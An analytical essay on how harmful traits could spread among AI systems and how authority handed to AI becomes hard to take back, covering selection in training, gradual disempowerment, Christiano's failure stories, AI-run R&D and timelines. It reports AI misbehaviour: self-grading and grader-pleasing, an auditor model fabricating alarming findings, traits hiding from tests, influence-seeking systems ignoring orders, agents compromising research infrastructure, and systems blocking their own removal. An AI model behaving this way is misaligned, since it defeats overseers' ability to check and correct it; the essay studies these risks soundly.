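A trait can last if something keeps reintroducing it. Suppose each generation shows a habit 90% as often as the previous one, plus two percentage points from new training data. The habit's frequency will settle at 20%, because 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20, and stay there as long as the data keeps coming. Old text on the web could renew a trait this way, as could a grader that a developer reuses across models or an agent's memory that its owner transfers to a new model. But the source limits how common the trait can become. For a rare trait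 to become common across AI systems without a growing source, the systems that have it must leave more successors than those that don't.

### Variation, inheritance and success

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits at least roughly, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits. The individuals don't have to be alive or want anything.

AI systems can turn out differently even when they start from the same model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model grade its own answers during training, without giving it any criteria. In 60 runs from the same starting point, with the same questions in the same order, the model turned out somewhat different every time. One version identified itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", and another learned to declare that its own drafts deserved full marks. Zhong calls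 this a toy project, and no developer would train a product that way, but it shows how much identical models can diverge by chance when nothing constrains their training.

Systems succeed, in this sense, when developers build on them, train new models on their output or copy the methods that produced them. Even a small advantage can matter if it lasts. If systems with a trait leave 1 + s successors for every one left by other systems, the odds of finding the trait, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. For a trait that 1% of systems have at the start:

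| Advantage per generation | Share after 50 generations | Share after 100 generations | Generations needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 462 |
| 5% | 10% | 57% | 94 |
| 10% | 54% | 99.3% | 48 |

At one generation a year, a trait with a 1% advantage would hardly spread within a century, while one with a 10% advantage would reach almost every system. Even the second trait would be easy to overlook for most of the first 20 years, because fewer than one system in 15 would have it.

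The table assumes that every successor inherits the trait. If a tenth of the successors lost it in each generation, a rare trait with a 10% advantage would slowly die out, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Copies of a model inherit everything, so imperfect inheritance matters mainly when developers train new models.

Luck matters too, because only a few companies build the leading models. Suppose one system out of a hundred has a trait with a 10% advantage, and chance also affects how many successors each system leaves. Under standard population genetics, the trait has a more than 80% chance of disappearing. A trait that starts out in thousands of systems doesn't face this risk.

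### Selection during training

Selection also happens within a single model during training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an account in which training selects patterns of computation that influence the model's behavior, and a good grade strengthens whichever patterns were active at the time.

A trait can spread in this way without being helpful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 confidently and 40 hesitantly, and gets 45 of the confident answers and 20 of the hesitant ones right. If training rewards only correct answers, 45 of the 65 rewarded answers, or 69%, will be confident, compared with 60% of all its answers. The model will learn to sound more confident even if its tone did not help it get the answers right, and it will probably also sound more confident when it is wrong.

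In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework is meant to measure what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning (RL), a question researchers have mostly discussed in words. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

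Variety could have this effect because it gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn a reward. If a developer spends 1,000 rounds of training on ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 chances. With 100 kinds of task, it gets about ten. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward, gets 1,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores the idea in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. This is a problem for developers, who vary training to make models more useful. But honesty is also a general strategy, so varied training could favour it just as much if graders reliably reward it.

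The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in grader-pleasing in o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find one.

Training can also select only among things the model actually does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When models tried both tools often enough, training taught them when to switch and closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their original play and the best possible play. When the hammer was rarely needed, training kept rewarding the key and cut the models' already small chance of picking the hammer by a quarter to a half.

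The same could happen to good habits that a model seldom shows, such as stopping halfway through a task to report its own mistake. Developers can get around this by giving the model examples to imitate first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives, arguing that rewards can only select among those a model happens to try out. What a model inherits from its training data therefore partly determines what later selection can produce.

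### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intended it. Companies and armies that hand more work to AI, with fewer restraints, will tend to beat more cautious rivals. AI systems that are good at staying in use will leave more successors than those that are easy to replace.

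Suppose two AI assistants do equally good work, but one organises its customers' files in a way that makes it hard to switch to a rival. That assistant will keep more customers, its developer will earn more, and the next version will probably inherit the habit. Neither the assistant nor the developer needs to have planned this. Hendrycks also doubted that the forces that lead animals to cooperate would protect people. Animals help their relatives and return favours, but people are not related to AI systems and may eventually have little to offer them.

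The main objection is that AI development is more like breeding than evolution in the wild. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals they liked. Developers have far more control than dog breeders, because they can retrain a model or withdraw it from sale. They also deliberately select for good character. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations to test and train traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A model given a small amount of this training did better than a comparison model on over 80% of more than 50 other tests of good behaviour. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts that varied training will encourage systems to gather resources and preserve themselves, but suggests that developers could remove these tendencies with more targeted training.

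This objection is right that competition doesn't have to favour selfishness. If customers and developers reject systems that deceive them, deception is a disadvantage and becomes rarer with each generation. If a trait made systems 10% less successful, the share of systems with that trait would fall from half to below 1% in 44 generations.

But breeders can select only for what they notice. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Rosu and Wang ran into the same problem when they trained a model to audit other models. They first rewarded it for finding worrying behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results. Then they rewarded it for correctly reporting behaviours they had planted, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results when a judge compared pairs of audits and half of the audited models had nothing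 wrong with them. Trained this way, a small model matched a much larger one at auditing and almost never raised a false alarm.

That outcome gives some support to both sides. The first two measures selected for the wrong thing, but the researchers noticed and replaced them. They could do so because they had planted the behaviours and knew the right answers. Nobody has such answers for a trait whose harm takes decades to appear, whereas developers get sales figures and test scores within days. Developers who find such a trait must also be willing to give up a product that sells well.

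Tests don't have to be very good to stop a trait from spreading. If a rare trait brings a 10% advantage, developers can keep it rare by finding and discarding just over 9% of the systems that have it in each generation, because 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. This works as long as every system with the trait has a similar chance of being caught. If some versions are harder to detect, as the liking for owls was without its system prompt, they will survive testing and leave successors more often, and the share that developers catch will fall with each generation.

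## Why authority that has been handed over is hard to take back

Developers can get rid of a harmful trait only while it is still practical to withdraw the systems that have it. Anyone else who hands decisions to AI may face the same limit. A bank or a ministry can keep the legal right to take its decisions back, but doing so may get harder every year until nobody seriously proposes it.

### When institutions stop needing people

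*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to the fact that these institutions have always needed people to do the work, and so would fail if they neglected them too badly. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

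About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely moved in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, workers may have few other tasks to move to. Income from shares or the state could replace their wages, but not the bargaining power they had because companies needed their work.

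Suppose one worker in ten goes on strike. If labour earns 60% of national income, the strike puts roughly 6% of that income at risk. If labour earns 6%, the same strike puts only 0.6% at risk, and employers can wait for the strikers to give up.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Rentier states, which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil, have less reason to listen to the public and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders that automated forces might carry out.

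Ideas have also depended on people to survive, because a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, spread and respond to ideas, so a harmful idea might outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give the minor example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, later took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

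These institutions may keep one another in check, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public opinion.

Fixing one institution can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the government's payments and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help citizens keep it in check, but would also leave it more exposed to manipulated public opinion.

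Evidence supports the historical parts of this argument, although historians disagree about how much taxes and armies explain the growth of political rights. The claim that AI will end the need for people is a projection, and the stable labour share shows that this need had not ended when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But the labour market might give little warning. In a simple model they present, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

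### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two routes to a similar outcome in *What failure looks like* (2019).

In one story, the trouble comes from goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find the one that wins a voter over, but it has no quick way to test which message best helps the voter decide what kind of society to support. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so measurable goals replace the ones they were meant to stand for. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only make them feel successful.

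For a while, people notice and fix these problems. Eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for people, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue measurable targets. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really are getting richer. Some countries try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

In Christiano's other story, training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way for such a system to gain it. These systems stay useful and look harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures in many of them at once, and people cannot recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and run into the same problem when they try to respond. If people are good at fixing small failures, there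 might be no medium-sized failure to warn them.

Both stories assume that developers have failed to make AI systems aim at what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues do not need that assumption, because in their account every system could do exactly as its owner asks. Better training would therefore do more to prevent the failures Christiano describes than the ones Kulveit and colleagues describe.

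The cheating researchers found in AI tests is a small example of a system pursuing a measure instead of what the measure was meant to track. A breakdown caused by influence-seeking systems is still a projection, and Christiano says any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why such a change would be hard to undo. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that did not want to go back. The last point assumes that the systems have wants of their own, but the lack of an alternative would be a problem even if they had none.

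### Decisions go to whoever decides best

A simpler argument is that if AI systems make better decisions than people, organisations that let them decide will do better than those that don't, so more and more decisions will pass to AI. This argument doesn't depend on bad measures, hidden aims or how governments raise money.

Suppose a bank's AI system judges 95% of loan applications correctly, its loan officer judges 85% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of applications, and the system will be right in 77% of those disagreements. An officer who always overrules the system lowers the bank's accuracy from 95% to 85%. Once the bank notices, it will probably tell the officer to stop.

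The officer would still be valuable if they could tell when to overrule the system. In this example, the officer is right and the system wrong on 4.25% of all applications, so overruling it in exactly those cases would raise accuracy to 99.25%. The argument for removing people is therefore strongest where they can't tell when the system is wrong, which is also where they are least able to notice if it gets worse.

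It also works best for decisions with a clear right answer. A bank can count how many loans its customers repay, but whether a town should build houses or keep a park depends on what its residents want. An AI system might predict the effects of each choice better than any councillor, but that doesn't settle which effects matter more.

Being better at a decision also does not give anyone the final say over it. Patients usually follow their surgeon's advice, but they can refuse an operation. People could likewise let AI systems make most decisions and keep the power to overrule or replace them. In practice, how long they could keep that power depends on how much they would lose by using it.

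### The ratchet

Handing authority to an AI system usually saves money straight away. The cost of taking it back comes later and grows as staff leave, procedures lapse and rival suppliers go out of business.

Suppose an AI system saves an office S dollars a year but causes H dollars of harm a year. Going back to human staff would cost R dollars once, which the office could spread over N years. Going back is worth it only if

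H > S + R/N

If the system saves $50 million a year and going back costs nothing, the office should go back once the harm exceeds $50 million a year. If going back would cost $500 million, or $50 million a year over ten years, the office should accept up to $100 million of harm a year, twice as much as before, even though the system is no better. The manager also knows what going back would cost, whereas people will probably argue about the size of the harm.

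A careful manager who foresaw this could still reasonably hand the work over. If there is a 10% chance that the office will one day want to pay the $500 million, the expected cost is $50 million, and the system saves that much in its first year.

But that calculation leaves out other offices. An office that takes its work back alone can hire experienced people from elsewhere and buy software that others still use. If every office has handed over the same work and they all want it back at once, there will be no experienced people to hire. No office has a reason to consider this shortage when it makes its own decision.

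A profession can start losing skilled people before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Students who expect AI to take over accounting have little reason to spend years learning it, and firms that expect the same have little reason to train them. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms a reason to use AI.

People sometimes reverse large handovers. In 2010, for example, Paris took its water supply back from private companies that had run it for about 25 years. However, the city could keep the existing pipes and many of the workers. If AI systems had been doing the work, there would have been far fewer workers to keep.

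### A tax office in five stages

Imagine a national tax office with 1,000 examiners, which hands its work to an AI system in five stages.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What people would have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Sorts tax returns and drafts letters, while examiners decide every case | Almost nothing, though a backlog would build up |
| 2. Routine decisions | Settles 95% of returns, while examiners handle disputes and suspected fraud | The workforce |
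| 3. The whole office | Settles disputes and applies new laws, while a few managers approve its summaries | Manuals, training courses, software and records that people can use |
| 4. The whole tax system | Deals directly with taxpayers' own AI agents, under laws too detailed for people to apply | The tax law, forms that people can fill in, and a rival supplier |
| 5. Links to other agencies | Exchanges data with benefits, budget and court systems in real time, and chooses its own replacement | Connections to every other agency, and an independent way to check the results |

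The office can lose examiners at stage 2 without dismissing anyone. If 5% of its 1,000 examiners leave each year and aren't replaced, 599 will remain after ten years and 358 after 20. Suppose each remaining examiner can train one newcomer every two years, and newcomers can then train others. An office with 358 examiners could get back to 1,000 within four years, but one with 20 would need 12. The remaining examiners might also have lost skills through lack of practice. If nobody was left, the office would have to start from old manuals, assuming they still matched the law.

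Up to stage 3, the office could at least make the decision by itself. At stage 4, it would need parliament to simplify the tax law. Detailed laws usually contain many small reliefs, and everyone who benefits from one would have a reason to object. The supplier would also have years of records in a format that suits its own system, which would make it harder for a competitor to bid.

By stage 5, the government could not close the office for even a few weeks, because it would need tax revenue to pay for everything else, including the rebuilding. It would have to run both systems side by side and decide which was right when their results differed. Few people would be qualified to judge, and the obvious source of advice would be another AI system.

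At every stage, the minister in charge has the legal power to switch the system off. The system would obey, unlike the automated army in Christiano's story, but at stage 5 switching it off would also stop tax collection.

### How much AI development has been handed over

Taking back control matters most in AI development, because decisions made there shape all later systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI development work AI now does.

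Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Claude Code became available in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than people. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

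*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share of work Claude leads is a closer measure of who decides what to build than the share of code it writes. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and because they come from the same developer as Claude, they could share with it a mistaken idea of what leading means.

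OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

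These percentages can't be added or averaged because they measure different things, namely lines of code, leadership of research and success on chosen tasks. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not the share of research that AI does. Long projects still depend on people. If a project had five tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time.

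According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning was only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

Judgement is moving towards AI as well, though less clearly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

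In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### Signs of a ratchet at the AI companies

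Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than engineers can read it. A Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on its chatbot's website. The reviewer is useful as an extra check, but it would have missed the other two-thirds if it had replaced human review.

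Some older ways of working are disappearing. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, and the OpenAI team that ended its sessions used the time for other improvements, but the early stages of the tax office would look similar to the people working there.

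Both companies are probably around stage 2. Their engineers wrote nearly all the code by hand only two years ago, so they could most likely do it again, though more slowly. The main obstacle to going back is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, it would mainly put another in the lead. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it.

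OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 provide a partial test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People could therefore still stop important work when they had a clear reason.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, the reinforcement learning work in the analysis used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models and 17.2% more on other models. The increase offset about 85% of the drop. This was a sensible use of expensive machines, and the restrictions were never meant to stop all research. But it suggests that restricting a single model may do little to slow development overall.

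Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how much AI was speeding up the research.

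### Would people be worse off?

People might have good reasons to want these changes. If the automated tax office makes fewer mistakes, answers questions at midnight and treats rich and poor alike, many people would prefer it to the old one. They might not feel they had lost anything when the last human examiner retired.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer, safer and better served by their governments, but have less and less influence. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. The milder outcome follows fairly directly from their argument, but the harsher one needs further assumptions, in particular that governments would fail to protect people's access to necessities.

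The main reply to the objection is that someone who prefers the system's decisions today has not agreed to whatever its successors decide in 50 years. When the tax office chose its system, it could compare the results with its examiners' work and cancel the contract if the results were poor. After stage 5, it would have little power to respond if the system got worse.

This shows only that people would have trouble correcting the decisions if they got worse, not that the decisions would get worse. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the systems are to go wrong and how much good they do in the meantime. A sick person might reasonably accept it in exchange for better medicine. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the loss of influence as a harm in itself, but someone who cares only about welfare need not agree.

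### Do owners and voters keep their power?

Handing work over to AI systems does not transfer legal rights to them. Shareholders would still own companies, voters could still remove governments, and courts could still enforce contracts. The AI systems would have no votes and, unless the law changed, no property.

Retired people show how effective this kind of power can be. They do little paid work, and few could fight in a war, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. Norway is another counterexample. It stayed a democracy after becoming rich from oil, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before the oil was found. Strong institutions can hold out for a long time against the change in governments' incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

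Neither example quite matches a society that no longer needs human work. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a government that cut pensions might face strikes by people it does need. Norway still depends on its citizens to run its schools, hospitals and army. No country has yet had an economy, a government and an army that could all run without most of its people, so any claim about what would happen to voters' power in such a country is a projection.

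Owners can also lose influence while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite their strong starting position. The aristocrats lost power to other people, though, so the example shows only that wealth can be a poor defence during rapid growth.

People also need good information to use their legal powers effectively. Shareholders of an AI-run company could dismiss its managers, but they would need to know that something was wrong and have someone better to appoint. If the accounts, the audit and the advice on whom to appoint all came from AI systems, the shareholders might vote every year without changing anything important.

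### Could AI help people keep control?

A well-aligned AI system might tell its owner that a handover would be hard to reverse. It could estimate what going back would take, keep manuals up to date and train people to do the work. AI systems could also help large groups reach agreements that are now too complicated to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

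This is a strong objection to the claim that people would not notice what was happening. It is a weaker objection to the argument about competition, because a company that fully understands the danger may still lose customers if it acts alone. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades and still find it hard to agree on who should cut emissions and by how much.

AI might help more by making agreements easier to enforce. Companies willing to slow down if their rivals did would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down. AI systems could inspect far more records than human inspectors. Each side would have to trust the inspecting system, which would be easier if people on both sides could still test it themselves.

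A warning is also more useful if it comes early. A tax office that received a good warning at stage 2 could start hiring again that year, but at stage 5 it would have to begin a rebuilding project that could outlast several governments, each of which would have to keep paying for it.

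## Whether the danger could take a century

How long people have to act on a warning about losing control of AI depends on how fast AI becomes able to run things and how fast people let it. Suppose AI could do nearly every office job by 2030, but banks, hospitals and ministries took until 2100 to hand those jobs over. People could then lose control gradually over those decades. A forecast of highly capable AI within a few years is therefore compatible with a danger that takes a century, though it doesn't make one likely.

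### How fast AI is becoming able

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the 196 days that METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025. The horizon becomes three to four times longer each year at the older rate and ten times longer at the newer one. If the newer rate continued, the horizon would reach a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in under two years.

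The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, some of which come from very few attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate they grow by that much in about four months. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change more, but this bias remains untested.

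Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models had passed this easier range by March 2025, so it doesn't explain their progress since then.

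Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

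In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

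Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI itself sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, and they could not establish where their model had gone wrong. METR's estimate is also rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

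Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. Both forecasts changed in response to the same report, so their agreement on earlier dates is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

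### Doubts about ability

Progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected leading agents' research papers, and they see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Running a ministry is mostly open-ended work, so these results matter more for the slow scenario than coding scores do. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

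Horizons measured inside AI companies are also much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Critics replied that some internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

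A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is only about five doublings. If ability in real work doubled every 3.6 months, METR's figure, it would trail the benchmarks by 18 months. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. Even if that doubled only once a year, it would reach a working year in a little over 13 years. For that to take a century, the doubling time would have to be about seven and a half years, or 25 times METR's figure. A lower starting point is therefore not enough to make AI slow to reach that level, although progress could stall, and completing a year-long task is not the same as running an institution.

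The economist Robin Hanson used to argue for a timeline that slow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described asking AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, which at a steady pace would put human ability two to four centuries away. His estimate was about AI's ability rather than its adoption, and AI has since progressed faster than he estimated.

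### How fast people hand things over

Most current arguments for slow change concern adoption. The best-known is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. The title misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

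In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. This claim is about adoption, so it could be right even if their claim about open-ended tasks, which concerns ability, is wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like AI automating its own research makes future effects very different from past ones. Even then, Narayanan expects no single laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work.

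New technologies can take decades to adopt. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the design of the factories. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts, and replacing it with one large motor saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor to suit the work, which often meant waiting for a new factory. Similarly, American firms bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

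AI will probably spread faster than factory motors did, because people can use it on computers they already own. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, and has forecast 12% by 2027. If the rise to 12% takes two years and the share then follows the usual S-shaped curve, AI will go from assisting with 5.7% of work tasks to half of them in about seven years, by the end of 2032. Factory motors took around 20 years to make the same gain. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by December.

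The wider economy has changed much less. Todd finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. How to Think About Technology's talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describes how people are adopting generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much authority they have given it. A clerk who drafts a letter with AI still decides whether to send it. The share of decisions that nobody reviews would be a better measure for the slow scenario. That share could stay low for years while AI use grows, then jump when an organisation changes one setting.

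Some organizations also adopt AI faster than others. AI developers handed over most of their coding to AI within about two years, while a tax office might take decades. Slow adoption elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the developers' decisions shape the systems that everyone else will eventually use.

### Small risks over a long time

A hazard rate is the chance that a failure happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Here, failure means that people can no longer regain control. A slow loss may reach that point without anyone noticing, but the arithmetic is the same. With a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of failure within T years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of avoiding failure over the whole period is the product of each year's chance of avoiding it.

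| Yearly hazard | Loss within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% at first, growing by 5% a year | 1.3% | 19% | 93% |
| 1% at first, falling by 5% a year | 7.7% | 17% | 18% |

These hazards are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the direction of change can matter more than the starting level. The growing hazard looks almost as safe as the constant 0.1% for the first ten years, but reaches 12.5% by the last year. The falling hazard starts ten times higher, yet the total risk from it never exceeds about 18%, while a constant hazard of any size eventually makes failure almost certain.

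A long period without a loss of control is weak evidence about whether the hazard is growing or falling. Suppose someone considers the growing and falling hazards in the table equally likely. The chance of getting through the first 50 years without a loss is 81% under the growing hazard and 83% under the falling one, so after 50 such years they should still consider the two almost equally likely. Yet the risk over the next 50 years would be about 92% if the hazard is growing and 1.4% if it is falling.

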